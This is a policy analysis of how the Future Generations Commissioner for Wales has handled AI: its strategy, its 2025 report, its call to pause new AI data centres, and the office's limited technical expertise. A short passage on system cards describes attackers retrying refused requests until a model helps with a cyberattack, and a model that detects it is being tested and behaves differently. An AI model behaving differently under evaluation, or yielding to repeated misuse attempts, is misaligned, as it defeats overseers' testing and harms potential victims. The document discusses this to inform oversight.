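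Ministers have agreed to review the indicators once every Senedd term, and the next review is expected after the 2026 election. The Commissioner has already asked for an additional indicator on food and diets.

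## Has the Commissioner's work on AI gone beyond digital inclusion and jobs?

The Commissioner's office has gone well beyond digital inclusion and jobs in its work on AI. Since 2023 it has written mostly about how Welsh public services use AI and whether their systems treat people fairly. But its current strategy and the main policy chapters of its 2025 report do not mention misuse of frontier AI or loss of human control over it.

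### Automation, language and digital skills

Under Sophie Howe, the first Commissioner, the office cited an estimate that about 35% of UK jobs might disappear through automation. It also published blog posts on whether robots should speak Welsh. The question matters because people who have to use English with every machine have fewer occasions to use Welsh. Howe published her main statutory report in 2020, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last months of her term, so most of her work predates the systems that made AI risk a common subject in politics.

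Her successor as Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, Derek Walker, spent most of 2023 choosing his priorities, and in November he published *Cymru Can* ("Wales Can"), a strategy for 2023 to 2030. The first of its five missions was to make the Act work better. The others were climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, and a "well-being economy", meaning one that serves people and the environment instead of pursuing growth for its own sake. Walker also named areas of focus that connect all five missions. The first was food, and another was "Artificial Intelligence and digital".

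Walker introduced the subject with AI's "opportunities, benefits, and risks for future generations", which is broad enough to include AI risk, but the details were narrower. Wales had a skills gap, and in some areas it lacked infrastructure and data. Almost one in five people had no basic digital skills, the highest proportion of any UK region, and people over 75 were the most likely to be excluded. Younger people and women faced a greater risk from automation. Walker also thought AI could improve healthcare, transport, education and public involvement, and help to save energy.

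Walker also wanted safeguards for transparency and accountability, so that AI systems would "prioritise human rights, fairness and social well-being". This is the closest the strategy comes to AI risk. These safeguards could apply to a company training a frontier model as well as to a council buying a chatbot, and he did not specify which he meant. But their stated aims concern fair treatment, and a system could treat everyone fairly and still be dangerous if someone used it to plan an attack.

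Walker was much more definite about food than about AI. He promised to campaign for a long-term national food strategy, help public bodies put food into their well-being plans, and make all five missions contribute. The closest he came to setting a task on AI was a plan, under the economy mission, to review trends "such as AI" and consider how Wales's economic plans could respond.

### What Walker found in 2025

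The Act requires the Commissioner to publish a major report before each Senedd election. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) has a chapter on each of the five missions and one on food. AI comes up in two of these chapters.

In the health chapter, Walker wrote that AI could improve services, speed up research and strengthen preparation for disease outbreaks. He warned that it could also produce "systemic inequality" if health bodies used it carelessly. He did not mention the risk that someone could use AI to help cause an outbreak, which health boards also have good reason to worry about.

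The longer discussion is in the economy chapter, where Walker found that the Welsh public sector was "not adequately prepared" to gain the benefits of AI or manage its risks. Public bodies and public services boards had not made AI part of their well-being objectives, though 84% of them had objectives or planned steps on cutting carbon emissions and 68% had some on nature. The Act makes public bodies report on their objectives every year, so leaving AI out meant they did not have to account for it in those reports.

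The risks he named were loss of privacy, carbon emissions from data centres, and discrimination, for example against disabled people or people from ethnic minorities. He cited the Welsh Government's Future Trends Report of 2021 as his source for AI's opportunities and challenges. That report is older than ChatGPT, and its age may partly explain his list, but he could easily have found more recent assessments, including the *International AI Safety Report* that the UK Government had published in January 2025.

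Walker also described other organisations' work on AI. The Centre for Digital Public Services, a Welsh body that helps public services with technology, ran an AI steering group, and his office was helping it write guidance on AI and the Act. The Wales TUC was studying job security and fair employment, and the schools inspectorate, Estyn, was beginning to look at AI's effect on learning. Nobody was coordinating how the public sector as a whole adopted AI.

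He advised public bodies to consider AI in each of the "corporate areas of change". These are seven areas of administration, such as finance and procurement, where, according to the statutory guidance, bodies should apply the Act. One of them is risk management, so a council that followed the advice literally would add AI to its risk register, the list of dangers that managers keep under review.

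Officers in Swansea used the council's risk register when they chose its well-being objectives, so an entry on AI-assisted attacks could eventually lead to an objective on keeping services running. But Walker's examples were using AI to monitor the social value of contracts, using it to predict climate risks, and planning the workforce. A busy officer would probably start with those and might never consider attacks.

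### One recommendation on AI

The 2025 report contains 50 recommendations. Only one of the first 43, which are in the chapters on the missions and food, is about AI (number 33), while the food chapter alone has seven. The remaining recommendations cover topics including preventative spending and annual budgets. Walker also listed 11 calls to action for politicians and public bodies, and none mentions AI.

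In recommendation 33, Walker asked the Welsh Government to establish a commission on AI's impact across "public services, workforce planning, and digital infrastructure". The commission would also set a national direction for "ethical and responsible AI deployment". Wales already had an AI commission for health and social care, dating from June 2023, so he was asking for one with a wider remit.

Such a commission could have examined some AI risks. Digital infrastructure includes hospital networks and the systems that councils use to pay benefits, and the commission's members could reasonably have asked whether AI made these easier to attack. They would have had more trouble justifying an inquiry into loss of human control, because many of the decisions that affect control come before deployment, when a company trains and tests a model.

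Ministers had no duty to set up the commission, because the recommendation did not come from a section 20 review. Six months later they published the AI Plan, which gave Wales some national direction, and their advisory group does some of what Walker had in mind. In March 2026 the Welsh Government (2026) published its responses to the 46 recommendations addressed to it. The government then changed at the May election. In a briefing for the new ministers, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales said he would ask them for an updated response by 1 November.

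According to the same briefing, 50 public bodies had responded, and they had adopted 22% of the recommendations and accepted another 30%. These figures are little help in judging the response on AI, because the only recommendation on it was for the Welsh Government. A council or health board that wanted to follow Walker's advice on AI could use his finding, but had no recommendation of its own to adopt.

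### From passing mention to "critical focus"

In evidence to the Senedd in 2025, the office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales listed AI among the opportunities facing the country, but AI was still a minor subject in the office's work. Its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) has a chapter called "A Focus on Food" but none on AI.

That changed a year later. In the annual report for 2025-26, published in July 2026, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales listed "Food & the Future" and "AI & the Future" under the heading "Critical focus". AI had become one of the office's seven main subjects, though its chapter was the shortest, at three pages compared with five for food and between five and eight for each mission.

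AI was less prominent in how Walker presented the year to the public. The foreword to the annual report is partly in the voice of Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050, who thanks people in the 2020s for clean air, liveable incomes and the chance to age well. Walker then lists today's challenges as rising costs, division, strain on public services, loss of nature and climate damage. His online summary of the report covered each mission's results and gave food its own paragraph, but didn't mention AI.

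Also in July 2026, the office issued a series of briefings called *The Long View* to help the new government plan beyond its first 100 days. In the briefing on the Act, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales described the fifth mission as a well-being economy "with a focus on areas such as food and AI". In the 2023 strategy, food and AI had connected all five missions. The phrase is only in brackets, but a minister who read it would probably assume that AI was the economy department's responsibility, whereas misuse of AI would fall more naturally to the ministers responsible for health and for civil emergencies.

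### Sorting the office's points on AI

The table below sorts the office's points on AI into five kinds. It covers the 2023 strategy, the chapters on the missions and food in the 2025 report, and the July 2026 briefing on the Act. A point is either a possible effect of AI or something that Walker or another Welsh body was doing, or wanted done, about it. A point repeated within a document counts once, and one that fits two kinds goes under the kind it mainly concerns. General remarks that name no particular effect do not count. The briefing mentions AI only in such a remark, so all 20 points come from the strategy and the report.

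| Kind | Strategy, 2023 | Report, 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and skills | 2: gaps in skills, infrastructure and data; people without basic digital skills | 0 | 2 |
| Jobs and fair work | 2: automation's risk to women and younger people; planning for the future workforce | 1: job security and fair employment | 3 |
| Use by public services, including rights and the Welsh language | 2: better healthcare, transport, education and public involvement; safeguards for rights and fairness | 10: better health and care; inequality in health and care; efficiency and decisions in public services; privacy; discrimination; effects on learning; guidance on AI and the Act; AI's absence from well-being objectives; AI in procurement and planning; a national commission | 12 |
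| Energy, water and land, including AI's use against climate change | 1: saving energy and monitoring the environment | 2: predicting extreme weather; carbon emissions from data centres | 3 |
| Misuse or loss of control of advanced systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All kinds | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Only five of the 20 points concern access, skills or jobs, and four of those five date from 2023. Between the strategy and the report, Walker's focus shifted from people who might lose work to AI or miss out on it to the public bodies that were starting to use it. This is unsurprising for an office whose main job is to advise public bodies.

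The exact numbers depend on how finely one divides the points. Several of the ten in the 2025 report are about how ready public bodies were for AI, and merging them would give a smaller figure for public services, though probably still the largest. The zero for misuse is more certain. Advice that hospitals prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks would have counted, as would a request that ministers press for compulsory testing of frontier models, but neither document contains anything like this.

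The count leaves out Howe's publications, the three-page AI chapter in the 2025-26 annual report, and both Commissioners' speeches and interviews, so it does not rule out that either Commissioner has spoken about catastrophic AI risk or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Of the office's other known work, Howe's material on automation falls under jobs and her posts on robots under the Welsh language. The most recent addition, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales's call for a pause on AI data centres, falls under energy, water and land.

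### How Walker treats other global dangers

Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, does discuss catastrophes and problems that Wales cannot solve alone. In his 2025 report, he cited the view of the National Infrastructure Commission for Wales, an advisory body, that climate change is a national security threat and that planning for the worst case is essential. He did not suggest worst-case planning for AI.

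He also cited the World Economic Forum's 2024 survey of experts on global risks, in which the four greatest threats over the next ten years all involved damage to ecosystems. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came sixth on the same list. That category is broader than AI risk, as it covers any serious harm from AI, but it would have given him a respectable source for raising the subject. He was writing about climate at that point, so it is not surprising that he mentioned only the first four.

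Food is the closest comparison, because it was an area of focus alongside AI in the 2023 strategy. Wales imports much of its food and has little influence over world markets. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales admitted this in the strategy, but wrote that it "should not prevent us from taking action where we can". The same could be true of frontier AI, since Wales can at least prepare its hospitals for an attack.

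Walker went further on food in 2025. He pointed out that none of the seven well-being goals mentions it, and argued that this made it harder for public bodies to prioritise it. An analysis by his office and the charity Food Sense Wales had found that only eight councils, two health boards and eight public services boards included food in their well-being plans. He therefore recommended adding food and diets to the Act's duties, goals and indicators.

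His reasoning applies at least as well to AI, which is also missing from the goals. By his own account, public bodies had left AI out of their objectives altogether. Yet in the chapters on the missions and food, he proposed no change to the Act to address AI. This may be because he had a clearer idea of what public bodies should do about food. A council can buy local vegetables or release land to growers, but it is less obvious what it should do about a dangerous AI system.

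The work on food has had results. In his summary of 2025-26, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reported that the number of councils in a scheme to put Welsh vegetables into school meals had risen from six to 18. He also said his office had encouraged 15 councils to develop local food plans and helped secure a government commitment to a national food strategy. These are the office's own claims, and other organisations campaigned for the same things. Still, the claims suggest that when the office works on a subject for several years and asks for specific steps, some public bodies take them.

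### The office's case for its priorities

Walker can point out that he consulted widely before choosing his missions. According to the 2023 strategy, his team involved more than 1,400 people from all sectors in Wales and combined their views with research on global trends. In 2025, he wrote that health and social care had been among the top three concerns they raised. Involvement is one of the Act's five ways of working, so ignoring their priorities would have set a poor example for public bodies.

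The Commissioner also argued that his office had to choose which subjects to focus on. He wrote in the strategy that the Act is "broad in scope" and that he expected to have the most impact through his missions, though he did not rule out work on other subjects. The problems he chose are large and already affect people. In the 2025 report he wrote that 29% of Welsh children live in poverty and 273,000 homes are at risk of flooding. Welsh public bodies can help address both through the housing, planning and health services they run, but they have far less influence over frontier AI.

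These are good reasons not to make AI risk a sixth mission, but weaker reasons to leave it out altogether. In public consultations, people tend to raise problems they know from experience, such as waiting lists, and nobody in Wales had lived through an AI disaster by 2023. The people with most to lose from a permanent catastrophe are not yet born and could not take part. The Act makes the Commissioner their guardian, so the Commissioner sometimes has to raise a danger before the public asks about it.

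Including some AI risk in the 2025 report would also have taken little work. Walker could have added a paragraph on AI-assisted cyberattacks to his finding on AI, next to privacy and discrimination. Planning to run essential services without computers is useful whether or not attackers use AI, so he could have recommended it without predicting how capable AI would become. Advice on loss of control over AI would have been harder to write, because the office would have needed someone able to judge the technical evidence. Councils could also have done less with that advice.

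Walker left himself room to change course by promising in the strategy to review his approach as he went along. AI was raised to a critical focus in 2026, which suggests that he has been doing that review. The next Future Generations Report is not due until 2029, but his team is already helping with the Future Trends Report that ministers must publish by May 2027, and he could ask for that report to cover misuse and loss of control.

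## Is the call to pause AI data centres a response to AI risk?

In November 2026 Walker called on the Welsh Government to pause approvals of new AI data centres, which goes much further than asking for a commission or better guidance. The call was probably not a response to AI risk, because its terms concern planning and the campaigns around it concern electricity, water and the health of people living nearby. It could still affect AI risk, because frontier AI needs enormous computing power, which has to be housed in data centres.

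### The build-out

In 2024 Wales had about 154 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity, meaning the most electricity the computers could draw at once. This was the highest figure in Great Britain outside London, which had 1,048 MW, according to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026). An average "hyperscale" centre, the kind large technology companies use, draws between 20 and 100 MW.

The UK Government announced two AI Growth Zones in Wales in November 2025. The northern zone has sites on Anglesey and in Gwynedd and will sit alongside a planned small nuclear reactor at Wylfa. The southern zone follows the M4 motorway from Newport to Bridgend. According to Woodgate (2026) in *Data centres in Wales*, a longer briefing for the Senedd, developers who build in the zones get priority for spare grid capacity, and large discounts on their electricity bills if the project is somewhere that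 eases pressure on the network. The UK Government is also paying for a team of planning experts to help councils handle applications.

The UK Government expects £10 billion of investment in the southern zone and more than 8,000 jobs across both zones, including temporary construction jobs. A Scottish countryside group that Woodgate cites found that most data centres have only 20 to 50 permanent staff.

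The table shows the largest Welsh projects in Woodgate's briefing, with Senedd Research's figure for Bridgend.

| Site | Capacity | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vantage, Newport | 148 MW when complete | Partly built |
| Microsoft, Newport | About 200 MW | Under construction |
| Vantage, Bridgend | About 600 MW | Council has accepted the plans |
| Prosperity Parc, Anglesey | 349 MW | Planned |
| Cardiff East | About 150 MW | Ministers are deciding |

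Excluding the first, which already supplied some of Wales's capacity in 2024, these projects would add about 1,300 MW, more than eight times Wales's total that year.

Welsh planning policy does not mention data centres, although the English and Scottish frameworks do. Welsh councils therefore have no national policy on how much weight to give the need for a data centre, and consider each application largely on its own.

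### Cardiff East

The most disputed data centre application is for the site of the Cardiff East Park and Ride in Llanrumney, which serves staff and patients travelling to the city's main hospital. *Air quality concerns raised over data centre plans* (Molloy, 2026) dates the application to January 2026. The applicant is Curtis Hall, a Northamptonshire developer. Cardiff Council, which would normally decide on planning permission, also wants to sell Curtis Hall the land.

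Electricity is the main difficulty. Gogarty (2026), in *An AI sock puppet might be Cardiff data centre's only supporter*, reports that some politicians fear a grid connection could take five years or longer. Until then, gas turbines would power the site, in a neighbourhood with many homes, schools and care homes. Residents also objected to constant noise and light, the risk of flooding, heavy water use and the loss of the car park. More than 3,000 people objected. The council listed two comments in support, and seems to have misclassified one.

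Jo Stevens, the local Labour MP and a former Secretary of State for Wales, was thought to be the first elected politician to support the scheme (Shipton, 2026, *MP urged to reconsider her backing for controversial data centre*).

The Senedd had earlier rejected a petition against the data centre because it was "a matter for the local authority". But in early September, ministers issued a holding direction, which stopped the council from granting permission while they considered whether to step in (Molloy, 2026, *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*). Council officers still recommended approval in November. Less than 24 hours before the planning committee was due to meet, the Welsh Government "called in" the application, which transferred the decision to ministers but did not settle it (Shipton, 12 November 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*).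 Campaigners still celebrated, because they had feared that councillors would follow their officers' advice.

They then began lobbying ministers. A template letter in Protect the Wild's *Tell the Senedd to say no to the Llanrumney datacentre* illustrates their case. It puts the on-site gas power at 49.9 MW, about a third of what the centre would need at full capacity. According to the wildlife group, the developer would fell 485 trees and destroy about a fifth of the remaining habitat of a protected dormouse population. The group also quotes an admission in Curtis Hall's own application that running the backup generators for more than half an hour would breach a short-term air quality limit. These are campaigners' claims, and ministers will have to test them. All the letter's objections concern the site, its neighbours or the climate, rather than what anyone would use the computers for.

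### What the Commissioner asked for

Just over a week after the call-in, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales called for a pause on approving new AI data centres until national guidance and safeguards were in place. He also wanted decisions about the data centres to be in line with the Act. His call was advice, so ministers could decline it.

The pause is narrower than the English headline suggests. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales headed his English statement with a call for a pause on "all AI data centres in Wales", which could be read as including those already running. The title of the Welsh version, Future Generations Wales' *Comisiynydd Cenedlaethau’r Dyfodol yn galw am atal pob datblygiad canolfan ddata*, specifies new developments and a temporary halt. A pause on new approvals would not stop Microsoft's building in Newport, and would probably not stop Vantage's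 Bridgend campus unless a later stage still needed consent. Those two projects account for about 800 of the 1,300 MW.

Of Walker's two conditions, national guidance is the easier for ministers to meet. They could issue it by adding data centres to planning policy, and it would be clear when they had done so. The other condition, "safeguards", is vaguer. It could mean limits on noise and water, or, at a stretch, rules about which AI models a company may train in a data centre. The Act would easily support limits on emissions and damage to rivers, and it would allow but not require ministers to ask about AI risk.

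Walker has a stronger power, the section 20 review. His review of energy planning covers the councils in Anglesey and Newport, where companies plan some of the largest data centres. He could ask those councils how they had weighed the centres' electricity demand against the needs of local people, but that question would again be about energy rather than AI risk.

### Supporters and opponents of a pause

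Friends of the Earth called for a pause before Walker did. By the end of October, 1,188 people had signed its petition, *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales*, which set four conditions. The group wanted a plan explaining why Wales needs data centres and how many it can support while meeting its climate and nature targets. It wanted firm rules on energy and water, with an environmental impact assessment for every centre. It also wanted communities to have a real part in decisions, and the Welsh Government to properly examine any application that meets significant opposition.

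CPRW, a Welsh countryside charity, backed Walker's call in early December. According to Shipton (2026), in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, it wanted the pause to last until someone could fully assess the centres' collective environmental impact. This worry is sensible because the system takes applications one by one, and five centres might take too much water from a river even if any one of them would leave enough.

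On the other side, the Labour politician Andy Burnham had already ruled out a moratorium in September, saying he understood people's concerns but thought data centres could be a "magnet" for investment (James, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*, 2026). The previous Welsh Government had argued that data centres would bring Wales new grid infrastructure that it might otherwise wait many years for. Its economy minister also told the Senedd in January that officials were discussing cooling technologies with operators (Senedd, *WQ98006*, 2026).

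The new Plaid Cymru government has been more guarded. Adam Price, its minister for enterprise and energy, told the Senedd that "we don't just want to host hard infrastructure" and that Wales should benefit from it. His argument is about who gains from AI, and it could equally lead a minister to approve a data centre on better terms or to refuse one.

### Was AI risk the motive?

The motive for a pause of this kind can be judged partly by which data centres it would eventually allow. One centre might store email and hospital records, but burn gas beside a housing estate and take water from a river that is already low. Another, on an old factory site, might run on offshore wind and recycle its cooling water, but be used to train a model that can break into most computer networks. A pause based on environmental harm would be more likely to allow the second centre, although it poses the greater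 AI risk.

The kind of rules that Friends of the Earth and CPRW want would stop the email centre and probably allow the other centre. Someone worried about AI risk would have little interest in the email centre but would want to know a great deal about the other. Both groups have a coherent position, but it concerns the environment rather than AI risk.

The best evidence that Walker was concerned about more than electricity and water is that he singled out AI, when he might otherwise have called for a pause on all large data centres. However, there are good environmental reasons for the distinction. Woodgate explains that AI servers typically draw more power than those used for storage, and that their demand fluctuates more. They also run hotter, so their operators use more liquid cooling. Worldwide, electricity demand from AI-focused centres rose by 50% in 2025. Not everyone noticed the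 distinction, either, since Shipton's report on CPRW describes Walker's call as covering all new data centres.

Walker's earlier work supports the same conclusion. In his 2025 report he named carbon emissions from data centres as a risk of AI, but did not mention misuse or loss of control. He may have become worried about those too by November 2026, and thought planning was the only area where he could act. But if so, national planning guidance was an odd request, because ministers could publish it without finding out anything about the models.

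### How control of buildings could affect AI

A pause on AI data centres could reduce AI risk even if the people calling for it never considered that risk. The argument that it would starts from the fact that training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. A building that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to hide than a computer program. Planning is devolved, so Welsh ministers can refuse permission for the building. Refusing would limit the supply of computing capacity that frontier AI depends on, and ministers would not need any power to regulate AI to do it.

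Each of these steps is true in general, but refusing a site would matter in practice only if a frontier developer wanted that site and had no good alternative.

AI data centres mainly train new models and run finished ones for users (inference). Woodgate cites an industry report that training makes up most of their computing. Training doesn't need to be near users, because the computers exchange data with one another, not with people waiting for an answer. So there is no technical reason why it couldn't happen in Wales, although many Welsh sites might never train a frontier model.

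Size is more of an obstacle. As first proposed, the Stratos project in Utah would have needed 8,000 MW (Wilkinson-Dix, 2026, *Data Centres, SMRs and the challenge for Plaid*). Cardiff East, at 150 MW, would have less than 2% of that, and the four Welsh projects together about 16%. A 150 MW centre could probably train a capable model, but a company competing at the frontier would probably want a larger one for training and use a site like Cardiff East for inference. The Bridgend campus is a better candidate for training, and it is also the one with plans already accepted.

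Inference matters for AI risk too, because a company running thousands of AI agents at once needs computing power, and so does a criminal who rents the same service. Fewer data centres would reduce such uses or make them more expensive. But a shortage of computing power would affect a hospital that uses AI to read scans as much as the criminal, and possibly more, since the hospital has a tighter budget.

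### Whether projects would go elsewhere

Cancelling a data centre in Llanrumney would spare residents its local effects even if the company built it elsewhere. The effect on AI risk depends mainly on whether the project moves, because Wales is no safer from a model trained in Utah than from the same model trained in Wales.

Developers have many places to look outside Wales. In May 2026 there were about 173 requests to connect new data centres to the UK grid, totalling more than 100,000 MW. Many are speculative, and the energy regulator thinks there are too many, but even a tenth of that capacity would be several times everything planned in Wales. Training is also the easiest kind of AI work to move because it does not need to be near users, so a pause in Wales would have the least leverage over the work that worries people most.

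A Welsh pause could still delay some projects, even if developers moved elsewhere and none were prevented. Sites with a power supply are hard to find, and the UK Government considers the queue for connections the biggest obstacle to its growth zones. A developer that gave up a Welsh site inside a zone might lose its priority and wait years for another site, or might have to find one in a zone elsewhere in Britain. The delay would hardly affect a large company with sites in several countries, but it might affect a smaller one.

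Ireland tried something similar when it restricted new data centres around Dublin from 2021 until December 2025 because of the strain on the grid. A pause on new projects leaves existing ones in place, and data centres still used 23% of the country's metered electricity in 2025. It is unclear from Ireland's experience how many projects moved abroad, but some developers might well have considered Wales, which lies between the Irish and London clusters.

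If enough places refused data centres, computing power could become scarcer and AI development slower, even if the people objecting weren't thinking about AI risk. Wilkinson-Dix cites a poll in which 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre in their area, and a count of 580 local opposition groups across nearly every US state. In Box Elder County, where the Stratos project was planned, two of the three commissioners who approved it lost their seats within three months, and both blamed the data centre. If Wales refused too, it would contribute a little to a slowdown that no single government had chosen. But a slowdown would take far more refusals than Wales could supply, and developers would keep looking for places that would accept them.

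### Safeguards on the building and on the model

Suppose ministers adopted the pause, spent a year writing guidance and then required every new AI data centre to use renewable electricity, recycle its water and keep a fixed distance from homes. A developer redesigns its project and gets permission, and the company that rents the building trains the same model, perhaps 18 months later than it otherwise would have. The safeguards would work as intended, giving people nearby cleaner air, but they would not affect whether the company tested the model for dangerous abilities or protected it from theft.

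Some of the proposed conditions could come closer to addressing AI risk. A limit on how many centres Wales can support, as Friends of the Earth proposed, would cap computing power as well as electricity use. A minister asked why Wales needs data centres at all would have to explain what they are for, and could hardly do so without discussing AI. Energy reporting rules might also help. Power demand can swing within fractions of a second during training but is steadier in ordinary cloud computing, so detailed records might help to show that a site was training models, though not whether those models were dangerous.

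Ministers would find it harder to write AI safety into planning policy directly. Planning decisions must rest on planning matters, and a condition requiring a tenant to let outside experts test its models looks more like product regulation. National security and cybersecurity are also reserved to Westminster. However, when Cardiff Council approved a data centre at Rover Way in March 2026, its planning reports cited the UK Government's decision to treat data centres as critical national infrastructure. If a data centre's national importance can count in its favour, an objector could fairly ask why officials should ignore a national danger. A planning inspector would probably answer that the designation applies to data centres in general, whereas the danger depends on what one customer does with the computers.

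A public body that owns the land can ask for terms, as seller or landlord, that a planning authority could not impose. Vantage's Newport campus stands on 46 acres that it leases from the Welsh Government, and Curtis Hall needs Cardiff Council to sell it the park and ride. The council could require the developer to disclose whether a tenant was training frontier models, and to rent only to companies that publish their safety tests. Walker could advise the council to ask for such terms. Curtis Hall wants that particular site, which gives the council some leverage, but the developer might still refuse or offer less money. An existing lease like Vantage's would be difficult to reopen.

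## Does the Commissioner's office have the expertise to judge frontier AI?

If Cardiff Council made a data centre's tenants publish their AI safety tests, somebody would have to judge whether the results were reassuring. The Commissioner could suggest that condition, but nobody in his office appears to have the training to judge the results. He could still do some useful work on AI risk, because outside experts now publish assessments that he could rely on.

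### What the job involves

When frontier developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document describing how they tested it and what they found. If a card reports that a model refused 98% of requests for help with a cyberattack, an attacker might still get help by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals and the developer may close their accounts. A reader would therefore need to know how hard the testers had tried and what else the company does to catch misuse.

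Claims that a model cannot do something are harder to assess. A model might fail to break into a test network because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. It might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. To tell these explanations apart, an assessor needs experience running such tests and, preferably, access to the model.

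Some of the evidence is confidential. Developers let a few outside evaluators examine unreleased models and sensitive findings, under agreements about what they may disclose. To get the same access, the Commissioner's office would need technical staff, secure computers and the developer's consent.

### Money, staff and workload

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales spent £1.634 million in 2024-25, and staff costs came to £1.54 million. In 2023 the UK Government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, enough to fund the Commissioner's office for about 60 years at its 2024-25 spending. The Commissioner had asked Welsh ministers for roughly £1.89 million for 2024-25 and received 11% less.

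The office had 27 employees at the end of March 2025. Its staffing over the year was equivalent to about 23 full-time employees, down from 27 the year before. Median pay was £43,190. An experienced AI safety researcher could earn several times that at an AI developer, so would need reasons other than pay to join the office in Cardiff.

The office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales currently has no post for AI or technology policy. *Team Future Generations Cymru*, its staff page from mid-2026, lists 23 people. Eleven of them work on finance, personnel, communications, administration or a leadership programme for young people. The policy posts cover health, long-term thinking, public involvement and culture, and several advisers help public bodies apply the Act. The 2023-24 pay tables included a "Solutions Architect", usually an IT job title, but that person left in March 2024.

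The senior staff have the backgrounds you would expect in an office that advises public services. Walker ran a co-operative development agency and was head of policy at the Wales TUC. An older staff page, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Our Team*, describes his deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, as a specialist in public law and devolution. Helen Nelson, who leads on climate and nature, brought more than 20 years' experience from environmental organisations. The director of finance and IT is a chartered accountant. Short biographies can leave out relevant skills, but the office would probably mention an AI specialist if it had one.

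Heledd Morgan, the director who helps public bodies apply the Act, has also led the office's work on AI. She told a Senedd committee in February 2026 that AI had been "a bit of a challenge" because "there's only so much capacity in our office" (*Equality and Social Justice Committee*, 2026). She said public bodies had shown more energy for working on food, and other organisations were already active on AI, so the office had mainly brought people together. It was also trying to shape guidance from the Welsh Government's new Office for Artificial Intelligence, and Walker had helped with an online course on AI for public servants.

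At the same hearing, Walker said concentrating on five missions had made his staff "much more expert and knowledgeable and networked" in those subjects. This is a good argument for specialising, but AI was not one of the missions. Food was not one either, though it has a programme led by a director.

Requests for advice take up much of the staff's time. In his summary of 2025-26, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reported giving expert advice on 492 occasions, more than nine a week. He had told the committee in February that the office gave 825 pieces of advice in the first three quarters of that year. The figures presumably count different things, since one occasion could produce several pieces of advice. On either count, many councils would have to wait for advice if a member of staff spent a month studying a system card. Walker told the committee that the office could not keep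 meeting demand this way, and that it was developing online courses and training other people to give the same help.

Handling confidential findings would also be difficult. The office holds Cyber Essentials Plus, a UK certificate for basic protection against common cyberattacks, and its internal auditors gave its computer security their second-highest rating in January 2025. It also strengthened its protection after the theft of one of its devices. This is respectable for a small public office, but a developer would want much stronger security before sharing details of how to make an unreleased model help with a biological weapon.

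### The advisory panel

Section 26 of the Act, as originally passed, gives the Commissioner a panel of advisers. Three seats go to the commissioners for children, older people and the Welsh language. The other fixed seats go to the Chief Medical Officer, the chair of the environmental regulator or a colleague, an officer of the Wales TUC and the head of a business organisation.

These members could help with some of the harms AI might cause. The Chief Medical Officer could advise on how well hospitals would cope with an engineered disease, whether or not its makers had used AI, and the Wales TUC knows a good deal about automation at work. But none of the fixed seats requires knowledge of computing.

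Section 26(2)(h) adds "such other person as the Welsh Ministers may appoint". In 2024-25 ministers were using this provision for people from four organisations at once: the Wales Council for Voluntary Action, Disability Wales, Stonewall Cymru and the Ethnic Minorities and Youth Support Team. They could therefore appoint a technologist without changing the law or removing anyone. They would have to consult the Commissioner first, and could pay the new member. The appointment would last between three and five years, and ministers could renew it once.

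The panel met only twice in 2024-25, in May and November. At two meetings a year, a technologist on the panel could not assess every important model, but could tell the Commissioner which claims specialists dispute and whom to call when something happens. The choice of technologist would matter a great deal, because an expert in getting older people online would suit the office's established interests but might know nothing about testing frontier models. Because ministers want AI companies to invest in Wales, they might also favour someone from the industry.

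The Commissioner could avoid relying on ministers by forming his own advisory group. He already has one on equality, with members from 13 organisations including Oxfam Cymru and Mind. It met twice in 2024 and contributed to the findings and recommendations of the 2025 report. Half a dozen academics and independent evaluators could do the same for AI, and organising the group would mainly take staff time.

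### Hwb Dyfodol

Hwb Dyfodol, the office's foresight programme, is the part of the office best suited to thinking about unfamiliar dangers. It teaches people to check whether a plan would work in several possible futures. In 2024-25 it held five workshops for 85 people from 35 organisations. It had 48 members then and more than 90 a year later. Petranka Malcheva, who runs the programme, is also the office's policy lead for health and prevention.

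The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' programme *Hwb Dyfodol* exists to help public bodies prepare for different futures, but none of its named projects is about AI. The programme supported the Commissioner's 2025 report and a report on the state of natural resources. AI may well have come up in the workshops or in its work on the next Future Trends Report, but it could reasonably have been one of the programme's first subjects.

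The Commissioner's office could run a useful exercise on AI misuse without an AI specialist. Managers from a hospital, a council and a fire authority could work through a month in which AI-assisted attacks had disabled their computers. They would find out which services they could run on paper, which depended on the same supplier, and who would decide what to restore first.

Loss of control is harder to explore in this way. People who don't follow the technology would tend to picture either a slightly better chatbot or something from a film. Foresight methods can help them reason about a scenario, but someone who knows what current systems can do has to help write it. Hwb Dyfodol hopes to form partnerships with universities, which could provide such a person.

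### Borrowing expertise, as on climate

The Commissioner's office can comment on any public service, so it will never employ an expert on each one. But it does not need technical staff to ask a health board what would happen if its AI supplier withdrew a product, or to ask ministers who in the Welsh Government reads the AI Security Institute's findings. A vague answer would suggest that the health board or ministers had given the matter little attention.

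This has worked well on climate. In its *Statement* responding to the Commissioner's 2025 report, the environmental regulator Natural Resources Wales says that its study of natural resources contributed to his analysis. The office has also joined a UK-wide partnership on adapting to climate change, led by King's College London and the UK environment department. When Walker found that only half of the public services boards had assessed their local climate risks, he recommended that all of them do so. By July 2026, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, every board was working on an assessment. The boards and their partners supply the local knowledge, so the Commissioner's office did not have to model rainfall itself.

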